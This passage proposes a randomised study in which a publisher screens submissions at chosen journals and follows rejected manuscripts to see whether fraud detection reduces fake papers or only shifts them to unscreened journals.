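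A similar comparison could test whether detection reduces fraud or only moves it to journals without screening. A publisher could introduce screening at randomly chosen journals and follow the rejected manuscripts for two or three years to see whether most of the fakes are published elsewhere.
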